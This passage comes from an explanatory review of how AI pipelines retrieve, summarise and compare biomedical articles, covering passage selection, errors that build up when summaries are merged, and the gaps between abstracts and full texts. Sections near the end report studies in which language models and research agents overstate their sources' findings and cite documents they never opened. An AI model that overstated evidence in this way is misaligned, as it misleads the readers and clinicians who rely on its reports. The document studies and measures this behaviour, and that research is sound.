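1. Software cuts the article into passages, often of a fixed length. Neighbouring passages usually overlap, so that a sentence at a boundary appears whole in at least one of them.
2. An embedding model converts each passage and the question into vectors.
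3. The system ranks the passages by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the question's.
4. It gives the model the *k* highest-ranked passages and leaves out the rest.

Tao and colleagues used passages of 1,800 characters and set *k*, the number of passages selected per question, to 5. These settings select at most 9,000 characters per question, or 39% of the median HIV paper. They would select only about 12% of an average social-science article, because a fixed *k* leaves out a larger share of longer articles.

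A search within an article, like a search across articles, may rank passages on the general topic above the one with the answer. If five paragraphs about a drug's safety rank above the sentence "Eleven participants discontinued," a system that gives the model only the top five passages (*k* = 5) will leave out the number.

Cutting can also separate a passage from the text needed to understand it. Suppose a table's caption is "Serious adverse events at 24 weeks" and its rows contain only drug names and numbers. If the cut falls between them, a model given only the rows can't identify the numbers as counts of serious adverse events. The system may not even select the rows for a question about adverse events, because without the caption they contain little that matches the question.

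Outcomes are separated from their definitions in the same way. The methods section of a migraine trial might define a response as a 50% fall in monthly migraine days, while the results section reports only that 41% of patients responded. A model that receives only the results section may assume a different definition of response, or repeat the 41% without defining it.

Abbreviations cause similar trouble. One of the HIV papers reports that ten participants "were included in the RAP" and divides them among groups TG1 to TG4. Earlier in the paper, the RAP is the resistance analysis plan and the TGs are treatment groups, each with its own drugs. When Tao and colleagues asked which drugs these participants had taken, one model named one of the four drugs and the others answered "not reported". The models failed to connect the groups to the drugs even with the whole paper, and a model with only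 the later passage could not have done so.

*Improving Contextual Retrieval for Long Documents using Semantic Chunking and Hybrid Retrieval* (2026) calls this problem context fragmentation and attributes it to splitting text at arbitrary fixed lengths. One remedy is to split the text where the subject changes. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions*, this method retrieved suitable text from an anesthesia textbook for all ten test questions, compared with eight for fixed-length splitting. *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models* tested four splitting methods on 30 questions about recovery from nose surgery. Fixed-length splitting did worst. The best method split the text by meaning and added short headings, and half of its answers were fully accurate. Both tests are small,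 and the headings may explain part of the gain on the surgery questions.

Another remedy is to put the missing context back. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) notes that some systems attach a summary of the whole document to each passage. A simpler version would repeat a table's caption with each part of the table and attach the article's list of abbreviations to every passage.

### How many passages to give the model

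A larger *k* makes it more likely that the answer is included but also adds irrelevant text. Vladika and Matthes (2025), in *On the Influence of Context Size and Model Choice*, tested different values of *k* on 1,130 BioASQ questions. Their system searched about ten million PubMed abstracts and passed on single-sentence snippets. The scores below are for embedding search and give another model's estimate, as a percentage, of how far each answer logically implies the expert's answer.

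| Sentences in the prompt | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.9 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 18.9 | 23.4 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 27.6 |
| 15 | 26.9 | 31.4 |
| 20 | 27.6 | 31.9 |
| 30 | 27.5 | 31.5 |

When given ten or fewer sentences of evidence, both models did worse than when given none, apparently because they relied on this incomplete evidence instead of what they already knew. Adding more than 15 sentences brought little further improvement.

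Vladika and Matthes suggest that the models missed information in the middle of long prompts. But 30 sentences are only about 1,000 tokens, so length seems an unlikely explanation. The lower-ranked sentences probably added little that was new or relevant. The drop between 20 and 30 sentences is also tiny. The figure of 15 applies to single sentences from abstracts and to models from 2024, and doesn't carry over to longer passages. Fifteen passages of 1,800 characters would contain more text than the median HIV paper.

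### Whole articles compared with selected passages

Koneru and colleagues compared the two approaches within single articles. They gave a model a finding from an article's abstract and asked it to extract the matching hypothesis from the body, then the statistical result that tested it. They scored the extractions with F1, which combines precision *p* and recall *r*:

F1 = 2pr / (p + r).

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. For example, precision of 0.9 with recall of 0.3 gives an F1 of 0.45. The first two columns of scores are averages over four models.

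| Text given to the model | Hypothesis | Statistical result | Statistical result, Gemini 2.5 Flash only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Top 5 paragraphs | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Top 20 paragraphs | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Top 5, with a specially trained search model and a reranker | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Only the correct paragraph | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Selecting paragraphs helped with hypotheses, probably because many paragraphs of an article discuss the same ideas without stating the hypothesis. For statistical results, the effect of selection depended more on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with the whole article than with any realistic selection, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 0.18 with the whole article to 0.35 with the best selection. Even when given the correct paragraph, the models scored only about 0.5 on statistical results, so better selection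 can solve only part of the problem. The articles were from social science, and Koneru and colleagues had removed the tables, where many results appear.

Tao and colleagues' test is closer to biomedical question answering. They asked 16 questions about each of the 150 HIV papers, such as which countries the samples came from and which drugs the patients had taken. They compared the 2,400 answers from each of three models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B) with answers prepared by people. When GPT-4o-mini was given the whole paper, its accuracy was 62.7% on the question about individual drugs and 88.0% on whether any samples came from patients whose treatment had failed to control the virus.

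Replacing the paper with the top five passages for each question lowered accuracy, precision and F1 for all three models. Recall rose slightly, but the increase was statistically significant only for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model.

The experiment may understate the harm from selecting passages. Tao and colleagues removed duplicate passages, which suggests they pooled the selections for all 16 questions. A median paper yields only about 15 passages, so 80 selections could easily cover most of it. A pipeline that answers one question at a time would leave out much more of the paper.

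When Tao and colleagues gave the models written rules for answering each question, every model had higher recall than it did with passage selection. Further training on 250 example papers raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the question about individual drugs from 62.7% to 80.7%.

Jiang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM*, found a large advantage in selecting the relevant sentences before the model answers. Their 119 questions ask whether a clinical trial's protocol or results paper reports particular details, such as how often patients take a drug or why a trial stopped early. A small model trained on labelled trial reports picks out the relevant sentences, and GPT-5 answers from those. This system reached an F1 of 0.822 on a test set of 40 articles, or 0.893 when experts picked the sentences.

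In a side test, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the whole article instead, and F1 was only 0.476. It rose to 0.591 when GPT-5 first identified the relevant text and answered from that. But the side test covered only ten questions on five pairs of articles, at most 100 answers per method, while the 0.822 comes from the full test set.

The scoring may also have favoured the selection system. If experts had marked no relevant sentences for a question, the correct answer was automatically "no", "not reported" or a similar label, which accounts for 49% of the answers in the dataset. The selection system follows the same rule when it finds no sentences. GPT-5, reading the whole article, had to choose the label itself and would have lost credit for finding relevant text that the experts had missed. The low score is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 cannot use a whole trial report. The result suggests,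 however, that a specially trained selector is worth having when the questions are always the same.

### When to give the model the whole article

It is better to give the model whole articles than excerpts when the system has narrowed the search to a few articles, the model handles long inputs well, and the answer depends on several parts of the text. Questions about treatment effects often meet the last condition, because the outcome's definition, the number of patients and the result may be in different sections. A million-token window has room for a few whole articles, so there is little reason to risk separating these details by using excerpts.

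Giving the model the whole article is also the better choice when the answer may be that the article doesn't report something. If five passages don't mention nausea, another part of the article still might. The model needs the full text, including tables and any relevant supplements, before it can reasonably conclude that the trial didn't report nausea.

Selecting passages makes more sense than supplying full articles when there are hundreds of articles, when the answer is probably in one passage, or when the model is small and easily misled by irrelevant text. A pipeline can also do both, using passages to find the most relevant articles and then giving the model those articles in full, one at a time. This keeps each input short and makes the model less likely to attribute one trial's numbers to another.

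Whole-article reading can be nearly as easy to check as selection. TrialMind, the system in *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, gives the model the full content of a study in numbered pieces. For each value it extracts, the model also returns the numbers of the pieces the value came from, so a reader can go straight to the source text.

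## Errors made when an article is summarised in segments

Summarising an article in segments avoids having to cut off the text or search for the right passages, but each summary can lose or distort facts. Most models can now process a whole article at once, but the method is still useful for small models, large batches of articles and pipelines that condense each source before combining them.

### Three ways to combine the summaries

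The simplest method is to summarise every segment and merge once:

1. The system cuts the article into consecutive segments.
2. A model summarises each segment separately.
3. A model receives all the summaries in order and writes one summary from them.

Tree merging replaces the last step with several rounds of smaller merges:

1. The system groups neighbouring summaries, adding to each group until it reaches a length limit.
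2. A model merges each group into one summary.
3. The system repeats this with the merged summaries until only one is left.

Merging summaries in pairs reduces eight segment summaries to four, then two, then one. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) also give the model earlier merged summaries when it merges later parts of a text, to provide some context from what came before.

Refining works through the article in order:

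1. A model summarises the first segment.
2. It receives this running summary together with the next segment and writes an updated summary.
3. If the update exceeds a length limit, the model shortens it.
4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches the end of the article.

The running summary gives the model context from earlier segments, but the system has to process the segments one at a time. In LangChain, a widely used programming library, merging is called "map-reduce" and refining is called "refine". MedEvidence, the test that draws on systematic reviews, uses refining for articles that don't fit in a model's context window.

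PaperQA2 uses a fourth variant, in which a model is given the question along with the passages it summarises. The summaries go unmerged to the model that writes the answer, but they cover only the passages that the search selected.

On LitQA2, Skarlinski and colleagues found that summarising ten passages instead of one significantly raised accuracy, while going from 10 to 30 added little. Passages of 750 tokens worked about as well as passages of 3,000. The choice of model mattered more, as GPT-4 Turbo's summaries led to significantly more correct answers than other models' did. These results provide little evidence about findings that depend on several parts of an article, because a LitQA2 answer is usually in one passage.

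Knowing the question helps because a summary written without it can omit details the answer needs. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) notes that later questions often depend on details that seem minor when a model compresses a text, such as exact values, units, negations and dates. For example, the number of patients who had a blood test may seem unimportant in a general summary but be needed to answer a question about side effects.

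### Seven kinds of error in an invented trial

Suppose a trial tests a new drug for gout, a disease that causes sudden attacks of joint pain called flares. The trial's report has eight segments.

| Segment | What it reports |
|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | Earlier trials left out people with moderate kidney disease |
| 2. Patients | 240 adults with gout and moderate kidney disease, 80 per group; group A took 50 mg a day, group B took 100 mg and group C took a placebo |
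| 3. Outcomes | The main outcome is having at least one flare by week 24 |
| 4. Follow-up | At week 12, only 60 patients in group B had a liver test |
| 5. Main result | By week 24, 24 patients in group A, 20 in group B and 40 in group C had had a flare |
| 6. After treatment | Patients stopped the drug at week 24; from then until week 52, flares were equally common in all three groups |
| 7. Harms | At week 12, nine patients in group B had raised liver enzymes, a sign of possible liver damage |
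| 8. Discussion | The drug reduced flares during treatment, but larger trials should examine its safety |

*Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) sorts factual errors in summaries into misinterpretations, fabrications and mistakes about details such as the type of patient. *PERCS* (2025) has a similar list, with a separate category for wrong names and numbers. The categories below draw on both lists, but separate out the errors that are more likely when an article is summarised in segments.

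| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A needed finding is missing | The summary doesn't mention the liver |
| Lost qualifier | A finding remains, but a condition on it doesn't | "Adults with gout", without the kidney disease |
| Wrong attribution | A result moves to another group or study | Raised liver enzymes in patients on 50 mg |
| Detached number | A number loses its denominator or time point | "Nine patients", without the 60 tested or week 12 |
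| Contradiction | A statement conflicts with the article or with another part of the summary | "The drug reduced flares" and "the drug had no effect on flares" |
| Invented content | A statement has no basis in the article | "Quality of life improved" |
| Overgeneralisation | The summary claims more than the article does | "The drug prevents gout flares" |

A summary that drops a qualifier often overgeneralises, but a summary can also overgeneralise while describing the study's patients correctly, for example by advising doctors to prescribe the drug.

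With either kind of merging, many of the errors can occur before the first merge. The model summarises segment 4 without any indication that liver tests will matter later, so it may write "most patients completed follow-up" and omit the number 60. The summary of segment 2 may include the doses but not the group letters. The summaries of segments 5 and 6 may state, without dates, that the drug reduced flares and that flares were equally common in all groups.

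In a single merge, the model's input states that nine patients in group B had raised liver enzymes, but not what group B took. The model may guess and attribute the result to the 50 mg dose. The input also gives 80 patients per group, so the model may calculate a rate of 11%, when the rate among the 60 patients tested is 15%. Two statements about flares seem to conflict, and the model may repeat both or drop one.

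Tree merging combines some of these pieces early and others late. The model merges the summaries of segments 5 and 6 in the first round, when it has little else to consider and can reconcile them if they still include their dates. But segments 2 and 7 are in opposite halves of the tree, so the model can connect what group B took with what happened to its patients' livers only in the final merge, after two earlier merges that could each have dropped the group letters.

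Tree merging also requires the most calls to the model. With eight segments and groups of two, it takes 15, compared with nine for a single merge and eight for refining (plus any shortening). The model can invent something in any of these calls. If it invents an improvement in quality of life when summarising segment 5, the later merges will probably keep it, because the model no longer has the article to check it against.

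Refining is the method most likely to attribute the liver results correctly, because the running summary may still include group B's dose of 100 mg when the model reaches segment 7. But the summary has limited room, so the model cuts older text to fit new results, and the oldest text describes the patients. By segment 8, "adults with gout and moderate kidney disease" may have become "patients with gout". The model may then write in the final summary that the drug prevents gout flares, without mentioning kidney disease or what happened after treatment stopped.

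### How often a fact survives repeated rewriting

If a model keeps a given fact with probability 0.95 each time it rewrites a summary, and the rewrites are independent, the fact survives *n* rewrites with probability 0.95ⁿ. The table applies this to a fact from the first segment, with tree merging in groups of two.

| Method | 8 segments | 32 segments |
|---|---|---|
| Refining | 7 rewrites, 0.70 | 31 rewrites, 0.20 |
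| Tree merging | 3 rewrites, 0.86 | 5 rewrites, 0.77 |
| Single merge | 1 rewrite, 0.95 | 1 rewrite, 0.95 |

These figures leave out the first summary of the segment, which all three methods need. If that step also keeps the fact with probability 0.95, the figures for eight segments fall to 0.66, 0.81 and 0.90.

Averaged over all eight segments, refining keeps 84% of facts, almost the same as tree merging. Unlike tree merging, it loses the most from the beginning of the article, where a trial report describes its patients, doses and outcomes. The earlier a fact appears, the more rewrites it goes through, and a fact from the last segment goes through no later rewrites.

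The independence assumption is probably false. A trial's main result may survive every rewrite, while a minor detail disappears in the first. For example, if half of the facts always survive and the other half survive each rewrite with probability 0.90, the average for the first rewrite is still 0.95, but 74% of the facts survive seven rewrites instead of 70%. The same 0.95 is probably too high for a single merge, which has to condense eight summaries at once, while each merge in the tree handles only two. If the single merge kept less than 86% of the facts, tree merging would preserve more of them overall.

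*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) makes the same case for trees. When a system merges pieces one after another, the number of times it rewrites the earliest piece grows with the number of pieces, but in a tree it grows only with the logarithm of that number. *ConCise* (2026) avoids the problem by adding each new conclusion to a list without rewriting the old ones. However, *MaxIM* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the total loss from repeated updating grows at most in proportion to the number of updates, and that a summary with enough room could in principle lose nothing that matters. Facts disappear because the summary is too short for them or because the model keeps the wrong ones.

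### Tests of merging and refining

In the most detailed comparison of tree merging and refining, Chang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 use each method to summarise 100 recently published books, which averaged 190,000 tokens. Four annotators read the summaries, marked every confusing passage and wrote down what confused them. The table shows errors per 100 sentences for some of the categories.

| | Tree merging | Refining |
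|---|---|---|
| Missing details about a person, object or place | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Missing details about an event | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Missing reason or motive | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Repetition | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Contradiction | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The annotators found no errors in 89% of the sentences from tree merging, compared with 82% of those from refining. But when they compared the summaries in pairs, they preferred the level of detail in the refined one 83% of the time. Overall, they slightly preferred tree merging, by 54% to 44%.

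When Chang and colleagues increased the segment length from 2,048 to 88,000 tokens, which reduces an average book from about 93 segments to three, the share of error-free sentences in Claude 2's refined summaries rose from 79% to 91%. GPT-4 did the marking for this comparison. With tree merging, the share stayed at about 90%. The survival calculation would predict the improvement in refining, since refining three segments takes only two updates.

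These results measure only whether a summary makes sense. The annotators did not have the books, so they could not check its accuracy. A clear sentence such as "Nine patients on 50 mg had raised liver enzymes" would pass their test even if the dose or the number of patients were wrong.

In *Divide and summarize*, Bailly, Saubin and colleagues (2025) tested whether segmenting helps even when the whole text fits in the context window. They generated 270 texts of 6, 9 or 12 paragraphs, with each paragraph built around one known fact. Five small models summarised the texts either in one pass or in segments, whose summaries were then merged in a single step. GPT-4o checked which facts each summary included. The single-merge method kept at least as many facts as one pass and did better with facts from the beginning and middle of the text. With this method, the small models performed about as well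 as GPT-4o did in one pass.

Bailly and colleagues then tried both methods on 587 scientific articles, including 131 in neuroscience and 128 in biotechnology. The merged summaries were at least as close to the articles' abstracts as the other summaries were, measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. That similarity would barely change if a summary gave 80 patients instead of 60. The articles were also short, averaging 4,400 tokens, and the largest of the small models had only 9.2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The result is a good reason to segment articles for models of that size, but it doesn't show that a frontier model needs it.

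A single merge can work well when each source is short. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* tested a pipeline like Clinfo.ai's. With Claude Sonnet as the model, the pipeline's summaries averaged 9.12 out of 10 for correctness and 8.40 for completeness, compared with 9.14 and 8.86 for summaries by specialists. Neither difference was statistically significant, but evaluators ranked the specialists' summary first in 26 of 50 cases.

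There is little evidence on full medical articles. None of these studies had experts check the doses, groups and denominators after models merged and refined full trial reports, so the error rates of current models on that task are unknown. The case for one method over another depends on evidence from books and small models, and on arithmetic.

### Findings that become broader

A model can make errors even when it summarises a short text in one pass, so any segment summary can contain them. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT the abstracts, without the authors' conclusions, of 53 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews. One summary said that certain antipsychotic drugs work for psychosis in dementia, although the review had found a negligible effect. Another left out which type of dementia the review covered, so its conclusion seemed to apply to all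 types of dementia.

In Tang and colleagues' study, fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's summaries contained a factual error when it read only a review's objectives and main results. When it read the whole abstract, it made more errors and missed more of the important information. An abstract has at most about 1,000 words, so this weakness in 2023 models is probably poor evidence about current ones. The researchers also found that misinterpretations and omissions could mislead a doctor, but their experts did not think that reporting four trials instead of two would hurt anyone.

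Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured overgeneralisation in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of three things: describe a whole category without a quantifier ("the drug prevents flares"), put a past result in the present tense, or recommend an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion. When asked simply to summarise them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced one in 40 of its summaries, ChatGPT-4o in 65 and LLaMA 3.3 in 89. (The increase for Claude was not statistically significant.)

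One abstract reported that a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for this group. It omitted the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and added a safety claim that was not in the abstract's conclusion.

The pattern was similar for 100 full medical articles. The odds that a model's summary contained a generalised conclusion were 6.7 times the odds for the article itself, and 4.9 times the odds for an expert's summary of the same article. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. Not all of these differences in wording are misleading, though. "Coffee does not increase extra heartbeats" is broader than "coffee did not increase extra heartbeats", but many readers would take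 them to mean the same thing.

Models may favour broad statements because they rate them as more credible. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated scientific conclusions, including those without quantifiers, higher than laypeople or scientists did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred statements without quantifiers for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly disliked them.

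Newer models still overstate their sources' findings. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) used a model to compare the main conclusions of research reports with the full text of the documents they cited. On one set of questions, this model classified as materially overstated 27% to 29% of conclusions by two OpenAI GPT-5.6 models, 52% of those by Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% of those by Gemini Deep Research. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of the classifications of overstatement, so the true rates may be lower. The questions also did not focus on medicine.

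These agents opened few of the documents they cited (19% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 2% for Claude Sonnet 5) and otherwise relied largely on search results. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had both models write their reports again, with the full documents, with instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or with both. The table shows the share of conclusions that were materially overstated.

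| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions | 26% | 44% |
| With full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

Much like these agents, a model that merges segment summaries can't restore a limitation that the summaries leave out. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds by 76%.

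### Cutting by section and recording facts in fields

Cutting an article at its section boundaries seems better than cutting it into equal lengths, because each segment then has one purpose. Lin, Menke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Divide-Prompt-Refine* on 46,309 biomedical articles. Their system sorts an article's paragraphs into six parts, such as methods and results, summarises each part with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and merges the summaries once. They scored the summaries with AlignScore, a model trained to estimate how well the source supports a summary, on a scale from 0 to 1.

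| How the system divided the article | AlignScore |
|---|---|
| By the role of each paragraph's first sentence | 0.762 |
| Into six roughly equal parts | 0.756 |
| By section heading | 0.636 |

Surprisingly, dividing by section heading was clearly the worst method. Lin and colleagues think that headings are too coarse a guide to what each paragraph does. Another possible reason is that they chose articles resembling those without abstracts in PubMed, many of which are case reports, letters and editorials that often lack standard sections. The result may not apply to trial reports, which usually have them. The summaries based on headings also contained more wording not found in the articles, which can lower AlignScore even when the content is right. The small gain from sorting by first sentence hardly justifies the extra step.

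All of these summaries were probably too short to answer clinical questions. The best version condensed articles about 50-fold, compared with 24-fold for the articles' own abstracts, and retained only 27% of the medical concepts in those abstracts.

Structured fields are more promising for numbers. Instead of writing a paragraph about segment 7, the model fills in a record:

| Group | Outcome | Patients | Number tested | Time |
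|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Raised liver enzymes | 9 | *not stated* | Week 12 |

The empty field shows that the denominator is missing, so the system can look for it and find the 60 in the record for segment 4. It can also match "group B" to the record for segment 2 and add the dose. A program can collect the records without rewriting them, so facts don't have to pass through repeated merges. When PaperQA2 writes about genes, it similarly stores the gene's name with each summary, so that the final model is less likely to confuse one gene with another.

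Asking a small model for too much at once can make it less accurate. When Lin and colleagues used a longer prompt that demanded details such as sample sizes and confidence intervals, AlignScore fell from 0.762 to 0.642. A prompt that had the model list the important terms before summarising scored 0.596. Larger models may perform better with these prompts, although versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters did little better overall with the simple prompt. Extracting the details in a separate call seems safer than asking for them in the summary prompt.

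### Carrying quotations forward

A system can also give the model sentences from the article along with the summaries to be merged. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) adds this to tree merging and tests it on 151 sets of legal documents and 194 books, all longer than 100,000 tokens. In the best version, a separate program picks out the key sentences of each segment. At every merge, the model receives the summaries and these sentences, and the program selects again from the original sentences for the next round.

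The table shows how well summaries by the larger of two Llama 3.1 models matched the facts in an expert's summary, measured by F1 score (multiplied by 100 here).

| What the model received at each merge | Legal documents | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 48.2 | 42.2 |
| Summaries and source sentences | 49.7 | 45.6 |
| Source sentences only | 42.7 | 23.5 |

Adding quotations from the source to the segment summaries helped a little, but replacing the summaries with quotations made the results much worse. A quotation takes more space than a summary of the same event, so a prompt of the same length covers fewer events. Merging quotations alone still scored better on AlignScore, so a tester who relied on that score would have chosen the wrong method.

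Ou and Lapata also checked the summaries of one novel by hand. The book supported 72.7% of the claims when the model had both summaries and source sentences, and 59.1% when it had only summaries. These percentages are consistent with 22 claims per summary, in which case the difference would be only three claims.

In a summary of a trial report, a short quotation can keep a number together with its group, denominator and time point. The best sentences to quote are therefore those that define the groups and outcomes or report results, rather than those most typical of the segment.

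### Checking the summary against the article

Checking each statement of the summary against the article can catch invented content, wrong attributions and lost qualifiers. To find omissions, the checker also has to go through the article's findings and look for them in the summary.

A checker needs the full article to judge whether a statement is fabricated. In Tang and colleagues' study, annotators who had only the abstracts of the reviews marked some statements in the review authors' own conclusions as fabricated. At least one of these statements, about how severe the patients' condition was, was supported by the full review.

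A model also corrects its own work better when it is given the sources. When Singha Roy and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to revise its reports without further material, the reports' score on expert-written criteria rose by only 1.1 points out of 100. With the full text of the cited documents, the score rose by 9.7 points. With only the extracts that supported or qualified each conclusion, it rose by 12.0 points, although the extracts were about a fifth as long as the full text. A summarisation pipeline could likewise retrieve the parts of an article that bear on each statement and ask the model to revise the summary using them.

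Omissions are harder to find, and most of the evidence on detecting them is from hospital records. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions that each of two systems found in 25 summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician considered 56% of the suggestions from a specialised detector meaningful, compared with 33% of those from a pipeline built on GPT-5-mini. Both considered only 28% and 7% meaningful, respectively, so clinicians often disagree about what a summary should include. Checking a summary against a list of facts chosen in advance is easier. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a panel of ten models judged whether such facts were present, and agreed with the majority view of seven physicians at least about as well as a single physician did.

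Once the checker has found the missing facts, the system should add them without rewriting the rest of the summary. *ReadingMachine* (2026) describes a system that lists the findings missing from a summary and restores them. The number of missing findings stayed high and tended to rise with each pass. This was partly because the check was deliberately strict, and partly because the system rewrote the summaries from scratch each time and could lose the findings it had just restored.

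## Full text against abstracts only: the comparison and its results

A system that reads only abstracts avoids the errors that come from cutting articles into pieces, and it needs much less computation. But it can use only what the researchers chose to put in the abstracts. To find out how much the rest of the article adds, a tester runs an abstract-only baseline, in which the same system answers the same questions about the same articles from the abstracts alone.

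### What abstracts leave out

Abstracts often omit harms. An overview cited in *Spin on adverse effects in abstracts of systematic reviews of orthodontic interventions* found that 47% of trial abstracts mentioned harms before a 2004 guideline asked researchers to include them in abstracts, and 54% did afterwards. Some of those trials may have had no harms to report, but *Abstracts in high profile journals often fail to report harm* concludes that abstracts underreport harm even when the article reports it.

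Tier, Verveer and colleagues (2026), in *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin*, compared the abstracts of 160 trials with their full texts. Ninety percent of the abstracts did not mention adverse events, and 49% left out a primary outcome, one of the results the trial mainly set out to measure. Both figures probably overstate what a model would gain from the full text. Tier and colleagues apparently counted an abstract as deficient even if the full text reported no adverse events either, and when a trial named no primary outcome, they treated all of its outcomes as primary.

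In *Reporting quality of abstracts and inconsistencies with full text articles*, Kamel and El-Sobky (2023) checked a wider range of details in 55 studies of treatments in children's orthopaedics.

| Problem | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Some eligibility criteria appear only in the article | 71% |
| The abstract does not report complications | 38% |
| The abstract does not give the length of follow-up | 38% |
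| Some secondary outcomes appear only in the article | 33% |
| Numbers describing the patients or their disease differ | 11% |

Eligibility criteria determine which patients a result applies to, so a model without access to them may apply the result too broadly. An abstract may also omit subgroup definitions, for example by reporting that a drug worked best in "high-risk patients" when the cut-off for high risk appears only in the methods section.

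Abstracts also tend to omit how much data is missing. *Prepublication abstract-only reports compared with full-text manuscripts for randomised controlled trials* looked at 77 trials in inflammatory bowel disease, and 52 of the abstracts did not give the number of patients who completed the study. These abstracts came out before the full papers, so they may be less detailed than the abstract of a finished article.

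Limited space is one reason for all these gaps, according to *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts*. But it doesn't explain spin, which means presenting results as better than they are. Tier and colleagues found that 77% of the abstracts presented a treatment as effective on a primary outcome for which the difference was not statistically significant. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found spin in 25 of 71 trials, most often the use of optimistic words such as "encouraging" to describe unfavourable results. The body of an article may have the same spin, but it usually also has the tables that a model needs to identify the actual results.

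### How often abstracts disagree with their articles

An abstract can also be wrong about its own article. In *Accuracy of data in abstracts of published research articles*, Pitkin, Branagan and Burmeister (1999) checked the abstracts of 44 articles from each of six medical journals, including the *Lancet* and *JAMA*. Depending on the journal, 18% to 68% of the abstracts contained data that differed from the article or did not appear in it.

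*A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* (Li, Abbade and colleagues, 2017) gathered 17 studies of the problem and reported a median of 39%. However, 11 of the 17 compared conference abstracts with papers published later, by which time the researchers may have recruited more patients or changed their analysis. The abstracts that a pipeline finds in PubMed mostly belong to finished articles, so the other six studies are a better guide, and the table shows five of them.

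| Articles | What counted as a fault in the abstract | Abstracts with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 264 in medicine (Pitkin and colleagues) | Data that differ from the article or are not in it | 18% to 68%, by journal |
| 400 in psychology | Much the same | 13% |
| 243 in pharmacy | Much the same, plus breaches of the journal's instructions and misplaced information | 61% |
| 40 on spine surgery | Much the same, plus leaving out relevant negative results | 75% |
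| 126 on diagnostic tests | Only the best results, or stronger conclusions than in the article | 23% |

The figures vary so widely partly because definitions of a fault differ, and a fault can be as small as a badly rounded percentage. The figures don't measure how often an abstract would lead a model to a wrong answer. Kamel and El-Sobky's 11% for numbers that differ is more specific, but it comes from only 55 studies and covers only descriptions of patients and disease.

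Omissions seem to be much more common than contradictions, but contradictions are harder to detect. A reliable model can report that an abstract doesn't mention liver damage. But if the abstract gives 12% and the article's table gives 21%, the model will repeat the 12% without a caveat, and a checker who compares the answer with the cited abstract will find that they match.

### What a fair comparison keeps the same

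A fair test keeps the questions, articles, model and prompt the same and changes only whether the model receives the abstract alone or the full text including the abstract. Many published comparisons change something else as well. For example, *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes a tool that searches the archive Europe PMC and picks out evidence from full articles where it can. A GPT-5.4 agent scored about 8 points higher on LitQA2 with this tool than with web search. This is good evidence for the tool, but both the search and the text changed, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from full text.

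The full-text condition also has to give the model the whole article. In one experiment in *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), an agent could read beyond the abstracts of the papers it found, but each read stopped at 12,000 characters. For papers whose full text the agent opened, the median share of the body within that limit was about 41%. Such a limit is reasonable in a product, but a null result under it would not show that the rest of the article was useless.

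A third run with no articles shows how many questions the model can answer from memory. Those questions are little help in comparing full text with abstracts, because the model will probably get them right whichever it is given.

The choice of questions can determine whether full text or abstracts give better results. Every LitQA2 question has its answer outside the abstract, so the benchmark favors full text. Questions written from abstracts have the opposite bias. Before running any model, testers should therefore have people label each question by whether the abstracts contain the answer.

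Wang, Shaulsky and colleagues (2026) show in *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* how much these labels matter, although they tested searching rather than reading. They took 1,656 statements about the genes of a social amoeba from a database whose curators had cited an article for each. A system had to find the cited article by searching either abstracts alone or abstracts and pieces of full text. The score is the average of 1 divided by the article's rank, so first place counts as 1 and second as 0.5, except that anything below tenth counts as 0. These figures cover only statements with at least one cited article available in full.

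| Does the cited abstract support the statement? | Abstracts only | With full text |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, in detail | 0.80 | 0.84 |
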